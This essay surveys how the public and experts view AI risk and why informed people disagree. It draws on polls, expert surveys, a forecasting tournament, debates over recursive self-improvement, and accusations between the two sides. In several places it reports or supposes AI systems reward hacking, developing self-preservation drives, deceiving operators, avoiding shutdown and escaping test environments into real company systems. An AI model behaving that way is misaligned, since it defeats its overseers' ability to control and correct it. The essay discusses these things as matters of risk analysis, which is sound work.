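The largest study of users is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. The study drew 80,508 participants from 159 countries, in 70 languages. Claude then sorted their answers, and one interview could count towards several concerns. The most common concern was unreliability, such as invented facts and citations (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss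 of human autonomy (21.9%).

The third category is closest to the case for AI safety, but it also covers AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and companies forcing AI on customers. A software engineer in South Korea came closer to the argument itself, saying "Humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself." Anthropic concluded that hope and alarm mostly coexisted within each person rather than dividing users into camps. A lawyer in Israel, for example, used AI to review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided. AI Impacts found the same mixture among researchers.

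The large number of interviews doesn't make the sample representative. People who agree to be interviewed by Claude about AI probably like AI more than most people do, and some may have held back criticism of Claude because it was the interviewer. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results. The study is better evidence of what worries users have than of how common each worry is.

Evidence from outside the United States matters because attitudes to AI differ so much between countries. In a 2025 comparison in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 91% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI, compared with 31% in the United States, which ranked last. So American polls are a poor guide to what users think in Singapore.

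### Where experts and the public part ways

Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024, and asked both groups many of the same questions (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*).

| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
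| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Think AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
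| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |

The two groups disagree about whether AI will turn out well, and especially about how it will affect work. They agree about several specific faults, and both fear that the government will regulate AI too little. Most experts have this fear and most also expect AI to be good for the country, so enthusiasm for AI doesn't imply opposition to regulating it.

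The experts were sometimes more worried than the public. For example, 62% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

None of the questions in the first rows of the table is about losing control of AI, so the answers don't prove that people who understand AI aren't afraid of it. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and a much better world a 70% chance could truthfully tick "more excited than concerned".

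McClain and colleagues also defined "expert" broadly. They invited authors and presenters from 21 conferences, some of them on business, policy or ethics, and the results cover only those who replied. Among these experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. A different list of conferences could therefore have produced a noticeably more pessimistic or optimistic group.

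### Fearing AI and using it anyway

In the October 2025 poll, 53% of adults thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them helpful. The second figure covers only chatbot users, so the two don't show that most Americans hold both views, though people often quote them together as if they did.

The figures alone don't show that many satisfied chatbot users also called extinction likely. Only 58% of respondents had ever used a chatbot, so the satisfied users were about 49% of all adults. Together with the 53% who called extinction likely, that makes 102%, so at least 2% or so must be in both groups. If every non-user had called extinction likely, only about one user in five would have had to agree to bring the total to 53%. The real overlap is surely much larger, since daily users in the Rutgers survey were about as worried as everyone else.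 But those users said only that they were worried, not that they expected to die.

Part of the reason some people hold both views is that agreeing with a pollster takes a second and doesn't commit them to anything. They may not think about it again until the next poll. People treat other disasters the same way. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let adult citizens pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war. Presumably few of them do anything about it in an ordinary week.

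Even someone who sincerely believes that AI could cause human extinction gains almost no safety from giving up a chatbot. Suppose that if all of the roughly 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems quit, the chance of extinction would fall from 10% to 5%, and that each user contributed equally. One person's quitting would then lower the chance by about one in 14 billion, and that person would lose the convenience immediately. An altruist might also count the benefit to the other eight billion people, which would amount to saving about half a life on average, but only if the labs depend entirely on today's users. A company that expects enormous profits later could carry on without them.

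Some people also have little choice. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the survey report, said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Plans to avoid AI don't seem to last long under these pressures. BetaNews reported in July 2025 that 64% of Americans planned to avoid using AI for as long as possible. Three months later, 58% of the Yahoo/YouGov respondents had already used a chatbot. If the two samples were alike, at least a fifth of adults had planned to avoid AI and had also used a chatbot, either before or after making that plan.

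SmarterArticles argues that protest is a better test of belief, and notes that only about 300 people joined a London march that its organisers called the largest ever on AI safety. The march took place in February 2026, half a year before the warnings that frightened so many people, so it can't measure the response to them. Still, such a low turnout suggests that most people are only mildly concerned or see no use in marching. Theusch sounded closer to the second group when saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

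Expressing a political opinion is easier than protesting or avoiding AI, and people's political opinions do fit their fears. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

### Is the public's fear evidence?

Popular concern is weak evidence on whether advanced AI would seek power or resist correction. The Rutgers researchers asked people to judge twelve statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, and the average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. People who use a chatbot learn that it makes mistakes, which is perhaps why unreliability was the most common concern in Anthropic's interviews, but they can't learn much from it about how a far more capable system would behave.

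Public opinion also follows politics. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%. Both parties were judging the same technology, so a change in its trustworthiness can't explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions. Much of the public's fear presumably comes from films, news reports and the warnings of people like Hinton, so counting both Hinton's opinion and the polls as evidence partly counts his opinion twice.

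The same weaknesses apply when the public is calm. If people rarely mention extinction unprompted, that is no more evidence against the danger than the 53% is evidence for it.

How much risk to accept, however, isn't a technical question. If AI researchers are right that the chance of a catastrophe is around 5%, their training doesn't qualify them to decide whether everyone else should bear that risk. The public has as much right to an opinion on that as they do, and most Americans say they want AI to move more slowly.

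## Why do informed people disagree, and does argument bring them closer?

People who have worked on AI for years disagree about where it is heading as much as the public does, even though most of the public knows little about it. In such a dispute, it helps to look for cruxes, the points on which changing someone's mind would change their conclusion. Much of the current argument is about four of them: whether AI will stay a tool, whether automating AI research will lead to runaway progress, whether human institutions will set the pace, and whether people can fix dangerous flaws as they appear. A confident, reassuring answer to just one of these can bring a person's P(doom) close to zero.

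### Tool or agent?

The best-known statement of the tool view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI's effects will be small. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that is highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask what AI will want.

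Those who disagree reply that a machine with a goal and the ability to plan, like the robot that fetches coffee, can cause trouble without a will of its own.

Severin Field tried to measure how far this crux divides AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field used Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety from transcripts of 42 of Vael Gates's interviews, then turned them into nine statements. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part, rating each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

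| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
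| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls the "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent" worldviews. Experts who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that people could switch it off and that others overstate the risks, and they wanted AGI sooner. Those who expected AI to have drives towards self-preservation were more likely to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

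The data only weakly support calling the two sets of beliefs "worldviews". Field drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that minimum, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so plenty of people must have mixed the two sets.

The averages also suggest that safety researchers and their colleagues disagree more about control than about agency. The safety researchers were only slightly more likely to expect AI to develop drives of its own, but the two groups differed far more over whether an off switch would deal with the problem. However, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them, and most had come through the same fellowship programme in Cambridge.

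About 77% of respondents (78% in the abstract) thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think the danger is real but the loudest people exaggerate it.

### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. According to the abstract, 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results this is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

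Experts less familiar with AI safety concepts were less worried. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% expected AI to remain a tool, compared with 41% of the rest.

These links are weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. People may also learn the vocabulary because they are already worried. And they can hold the idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, though most did not know the term "instrumental convergence", the argument that predicts them.

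If informed people disagreed mainly out of ignorance, a good explanation should change their minds. Field tested this by giving each participant one of four short texts at random: a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants liked Russell's passage best. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little for Field to rule out chance, and the alarming texts did not clearly raise it more than the *Wired* article did. The test could have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, and they read for less than five minutes.

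### Will automated research run away?

AI companies are now trying to automate AI research. If an AI system designed a better system, which then designed a better one still, that would be recursive self-improvement. Whether the process would speed up or stall depends on how much better each new system is at research compared with how much harder the next improvement is to find.

Suppose AI takes 12 months to become twice as good at AI research. If the next doubling is no harder, it takes the improved AI 6 months, and the one after that takes 3. The doublings keep getting faster until they reach some physical limit, all within two years. If each doubling is three times as hard as the last, the next takes 18 months and the one after that 27, so progress keeps slowing down. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to the truth, and a fairly small change in the assumed difficulty can switch the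 outcome from one to the other.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI progress to accelerate. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many measures of success that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen before or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He expects AI that is good at machine-learning research to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. This progress would extend to many kinds of tasks, as improvements in AI usually do. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

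Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that finding a measure AI can't game is most of the work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a related doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they think most tests of self-improvement measure the first kind. When they had frontier AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

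That is good evidence that AI can't yet replace a whole research team. It is weaker evidence against an acceleration, since an AI could write bad papers and still find better ways to train models. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Conitzer describes asking an ordinary commercial AI system to train a language model from scratch. The system did so without further help, and it tested several improvements when asked for them. The resulting model was poor, as expected with so little computing power. Conitzer takes this to show that AI can carry out many of the steps, but not that it can come up with radically new ideas.

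Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives perhaps the most careful version of the doubt. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought Erdil together with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress. Their main disagreement is about a software-only singularity, in which the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but AI uses them so much more efficiently that the feedback loop continues through many factors of ten. AI might then make ten years of progress in six months.

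Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence and gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Patel had planned a debate but found that the two agreed on much more than expected. Both thought that a 20% chance, let alone a 50% one, was high enough for society to need a serious plan. Kokotajlo also corrected Patel's introduction, which said he believed AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. He claims instead that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI without a substantial slowdown.

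### Do human institutions set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than the speed of the technology will. They sort opinion by how seriously a person takes AI's potential and how seriously the person takes the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. They think many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics take only the potential seriously. In their view, both groups assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, so the critics concentrate on slowing it down.

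Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An AI may find promising drugs very quickly, but doctors still have to test them on patients, and clinical trials take years. The researchers want to know which parts of drug testing could safely go faster, for example by simulating some of it on computers.

People at the frontier labs accept some of this. Conitzer quotes a post about AI building itself, in which Anthropic staff argued that more intelligence does not let anyone learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows it.

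The weakness of the argument is that slow institutions may delay the benefits of AI more than the dangers. A hospital has to approve a new drug before anyone takes it, but an AI system that breaks into computers, copies itself and deceives its operators needs no such approval. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre, with no experience of the outside world, could be so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it. He thinks that unless development slows, there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

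Kapoor and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to strengthen everything an AI might attack. They expect highly capable models to be widely available whatever happens, and see alignment as only one of several defences. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover. Resilience would help a great deal against many limited attacks. It may not help against a system that outthinks its opponents at every step, so the dispute returns to whether runaway progress will produce such a system.

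### Can people fix the flaws as they appear?

Engineers usually make technology safe by trial and error. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, and later aircraft are safer. Many sceptics expect AI to become safe in the same way. They think dangers will become visible while still small, companies will have strong reasons to deal with them, and very good but imperfect guardrails will be enough.

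Christiano agrees with this up to a point. AI systems often reward hack, meaning they earn a high score in training in a way the trainers did not intend. Christiano expects that preventing these tricks one by one, and building better ways to grade AI's work, will help for the next few generations of models. He does not expect this to work indefinitely, and he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves as they improve.

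Conitzer is doubtful about that hope. He argues that if people hand alignment research over to an AI completely, building that AI is the last alignment work they will ever do, so they have to get it right. He also points out that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated them.

This record partly supports both sides. Researchers noticed the failures and could work on them, as the optimists expect. But they noticed them after they had happened, and trial and error works only while people can recover from the errors. The disagreement therefore depends on whether enough smaller errors to learn from will come before the first one that people can't recover from.

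### Imagining different things

Two people can also use the same words and have different events in mind. At a meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group trying to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. One person dropped out because they couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others proposed conditions ranging from fixing computer security weaknesses to ensuring the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

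Conitzer concluded that they were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI that hacks systems and proves theorems but stays mostly inside computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still thinks in terms people can follow. A few imagined AI that understands the world in ways people can't grasp. For such an AI, asking humans for guidance would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer doesn't know of anyone who has worked out which outcome to expect. Better computer security would be a sensible precaution against the first kind of AI but nearly irrelevant against the last.

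Professional habits affect how willing people are to imagine such things at all. AI researchers promised too much in earlier decades, and the periods of disappointment that followed, known as AI winters, damaged the field's reputation. Academics learned to value rigorous results and distrust predictions. Conitzer remembers being taken aback at a 2017 conference when a stranger's first question was when the intelligence explosion would happen. He writes that academics are still somewhat more cautious than others, but AI can now do so much that describing the present takes little speculation.

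### Two experiments in persuasion

If these cruxes are what divides people, discussing them for long enough ought to narrow the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this twice.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters, worked together, and had an incentive to write arguments that would persuade one another. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

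Critics offered plausible explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments and had too many other questions to deal with. Another commenter thought the tournament lacked people with real expertise in machine learning.

The institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in March 2024, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters whom the team chose from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and others knowledgeable about AI, whom the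 team expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended or approved the concerned group's domain experts.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned experts from organisations including DeepMind. The two groups argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when a discussion turned hostile. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group.

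| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Every sceptic was less worried than every member of the concerned group, both before and after the study. Even the modest change in the medians overstates the effect of argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4 with more alarm than they had expected. Only one cited a better understanding of a factual question, which was how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

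Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which AI holds all the power but billions of people live comfortably would not count. One concerned participant's estimate fell partly for this reason, because some of their worry shifted from catastrophe to an AI takeover. But the definition can't explain most of the gap between the concerned and skeptical groups. When the team asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptical group's was 1%.

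### How much would the cruxes settle?

The team and the participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising ones, almost all of which would have a clear answer by 2030, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely, and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, the concerned group would be slightly reassured. The team calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

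That sounds tiny, but it can't be very large, because a confident person who reasons consistently must expect to stay confident. For example, someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises the estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The team also asked about one event at a time, so nobody knows how far the sceptics would move if several surprising things happened together.

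The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about progress on alignment and war between major powers. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Each group would also give a lot of weight to its own peers' views. If leading alignment researchers changed their minds, the median concerned participant would give catastrophe a 6% chance, compared with 32% if they did not. If superforecasters as a group changed their minds, the median sceptic would give it a 1% chance, compared with 0.02% if they did not.

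Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because, when people whose reasoning one trusts change their minds, it suggests they have surprising new information. It could also be conformity. Either way, outsiders can achieve less by argument, because each side is partly waiting for its own members to change their minds.

### Why did weeks of argument do so little?

Misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement well. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants at the end of the study for the best arguments on both sides, each group described the other's case much as the other group did. Most were satisfied with their opponents, though a few complained that the other side had misunderstood them or got facts wrong. A person might be able to summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, but participants spent 80 hours on the subject, which is more than most people ever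 will.

The choice of participants partly explains why argument moved them so little. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament full of arguments about AI risk and still put the risk below 1%, so people easily persuaded by those arguments were less likely to qualify. The concerned participants had mostly chosen to work on AI or on large-scale risks, and had surely heard the usual objections. Repeating an argument that someone has already considered gives them no new evidence. The study therefore shows how hard it is to move informed people who have made up their minds, but not how newcomers would respond.

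More fundamentally, the two groups started from different assumptions about what would happen by default. Sceptics said that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants said that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five such things, each with an independent 50% chance, the risk of extinction is about 3% if all five must go wrong and about 97% if all five must go right. Two people could therefore agree on all five probabilities and still give very different estimates of the risk, because neither has shown which calculation applies.

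The choice of default reflects habits of thought that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theories with many steps and no real examples. The concerned group relied more on such theories and on a different precedent, the extinction of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Both are reasonable ways to think about something that has never happened, and eight weeks of discussing AI gives people little reason to drop a habit that has worked well for them elsewhere.

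The disagreement also shrank when the team asked about the next thousand years and included more kinds of severe harm, such as a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was then 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both groups thought AI would almost certainly exceed people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics regarded their own estimates of existential risk as worryingly high, so they took the danger more seriously than a figure of 0.12% suggests.

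This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scientists who had worked with their opponents in other disputes. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated, often because both theories had become more precise but neither had won. Those scientists could usually test their theories with an experiment, whereas the participants in 2023 were arguing about an event that might occur decades later.

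### Minds that changed

Events have changed the minds of some researchers whom years of argument about dangerous AI had not persuaded. In May 2023 Hinton told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. Bengio described a similar shift after ChatGPT came out. Both came to think such machines might arrive within their lifetimes.

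In the autumn of 2026, Patel changed his mind about how soon superintelligence would arrive. Early that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away, and for a year and a half he had argued that current models lacked basic abilities to learn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that AI may be only a couple of years, or even a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He says he changed his mind partly because of three months of debating people about it, and partly because of new evidence of AI's progress in areas where a computer can check the answers.

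The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that many sceptics should have changed their minds by now. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that there would be warning signs first: AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI would solve major mathematical problems. They would have said that this would be the time to panic. He writes that all of this has now happened, and he has no patience with people who respond by choosing a new test that AI has not yet passed.

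He is right that a test means nothing if nobody ever gives up an opinion that fails it. But sometimes the old test was a bad one. Many people assumed that only a generally intelligent machine could solve a famous mathematical problem, but Patel remarks that GPT-6 can solve such problems and still can't edit his videos. A sceptic who now asks for a different test may have learned that mathematics is easier to automate than it looked. Aaronson's other sign, agents that escape containment, is harder to dismiss because it directly concerns whether people can control AI.

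The participants in the 2023 study had considered some of this news in advance, since one of the possible cruxes was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave catastrophe a 0.12% chance if it did and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned participants would have been very slightly less worried if AI succeeded. Yet AI's success in mathematics is a large part of what changed Patel's mind.

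The likely explanation is that Patel changed his mind about when powerful AI will arrive, while the forecasters were estimating whether it would be deadly by 2100. They already expected it to exist by then, so they learned little from an early sign of it. The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 showed the same pattern. Respondents expected powerful AI sooner, but their median estimates of the chance of extinction did not change. Impressive new capabilities seem to shift opinions about timing much more easily than opinions about danger. They can still make people far more worried, as they did Hinton, if those people had been reassured mainly by thinking the problem belonged to a later generation.

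Famous changes of mind are also a biased sample, for the same reason that resignations are. LeCun saw the same systems in 2023 and did not change his mind. Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind are good evidence that the new systems surprised some very knowledgeable people, but much weaker evidence that most such people reacted the same way.

In 2023 the sceptics told Rosenberg and colleagues that theory did not persuade them, but that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would. In 2026 AI models broke out of test environments and into the systems of real companies, which is at least part of what the sceptics asked for. The same 22 people could easily be asked the original questions again. If the sceptics' median is still near 0.12%, they were probably wrong about what would change their minds. If it has risen to 1% or more, the demonstrations have changed their minds after weeks of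 argument failed to.

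## Are the opponents unserious, dishonest or insane?

People who explain their views carefully and still meet disagreement often decide that something is wrong with the other person. In the dispute over AI, each side has accused the other of greed, dishonesty or a refusal to face facts. Some of these accusations contain a serious point, but most don't address whether the opponent is right.

### What each side says about the other

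On 6 June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told people to stop "freaking out" about AI. He was writing on the website of a16z, a firm he co-founded that invests in AI companies. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* (Guzman, 2023) describes the piece as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen wrote that "AI risk" had turned into a cult. He compared it to movements that await the end of the world, because its members expect a great transformation and think only drastic action can prevent disaster.

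Andreessen also borrowed a distinction that economists draw from Prohibition in the United States. "Baptists" sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while "bootleggers" wanted the ban because they made money selling it illegally. He thinks many professional safety researchers are bootleggers, "paid to be doomers".

Other critics, with very different politics, attack the movement's origins. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies that include transhumanism and effective altruism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the ambition to build AGI back to the eugenics movement. They also accuse supporters of building AGI of using the language of safety to evade accountability. They treat the people racing to build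 AGI and many of those warning about it as parts of one movement.

Both sides made accusations in an exchange in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* quotes him as saying that many people were "pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity". He added that some were spending huge sums to persuade the public that AI was only a tool.

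David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry's interests, for example by keeping out competitors.

President Donald Trump made similar accusations in September 2026. He first said he had no concerns about extinction from AI, in the same week that lab staff, US lawmakers and the European Union were calling for limits (Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Days later he called the risks a hoax and attempts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu (2026),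 in *I am the Hoax Buster*).

Safety advocates more often accuse their opponents of recklessness. In the same month, AI researchers accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. If someone puts the chance of extinction at 10% and keeps building the technology, a critic can call them reckless without settling how dangerous AI is, because they are taking an enormous gamble by their own estimate. But if they sincerely put the chance at one in a million, the critic first has to show that the estimate is wrong.

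### Do people gain by warning?

The charge that AI companies' safety warnings are marketing is plausible. Safety rules cost a start-up more, relative to its size, than they cost an established company. Nervous customers may also prefer the company that seems most careful. A security expert told Crilly (*Security expert*, 2026) that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were pure hype. Crilly writes that the company presents itself as the only one people can really trust.

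Anthropic's replies do little to settle whether it is seeking favourable regulation, because a company that was would say much the same. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei rejected the accusation, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

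The events of September 2026 are a better test. Amodei published an essay calling for a deliberate slowdown while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell that week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety concerns would delay his company's listing. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, concludes that the companies have a strong market incentive not to slow down, even if they sincerely want to (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).

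The warnings also drew political opposition. On 24 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the president's allies were targeting Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". If the warnings were meant to win the government's favour, they were not working.

But these facts don't clear the companies completely. By then Anthropic was the world's most valuable AI start-up, so years of warnings had evidently not ruined its business. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. If the four companies slowed down together, they might keep their lead over smaller rivals, which is roughly what Andreessen's bootleggers would want. A fall in share prices shows that investors expected a slowdown to be expensive, but not how much Amodei personally lost by suggesting one.

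Andreessen's best point is that people who say they fear AI keep building and funding it. "Watch their actions, not their words," he advises. He suspects vanity, and quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Martin's explanation is that each company would like to slow down but fears that the others would take advantage. Worried people would keep building under either explanation, so we can't tell from their actions which is right.

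The marketing theory is much worse at explaining concern among people who have nothing to sell. Coxon, who insisted that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, gave up a job at Anthropic. The academics in the AI Impacts survey got the same reward whatever they answered, and their median estimate was the same as industry's. A hoax is even less plausible, because it requires people who know that the story is false. Hundreds of researchers would have had to give the same false impression in a survey that published only anonymised answers. Trump's own administration was quietly split over whether to rein in AI, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), so the hoax would also have had to fool some of his officials.

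Even a warning that someone profits from can be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms benefit from people's fear of fire.

### Are the sceptics bought?

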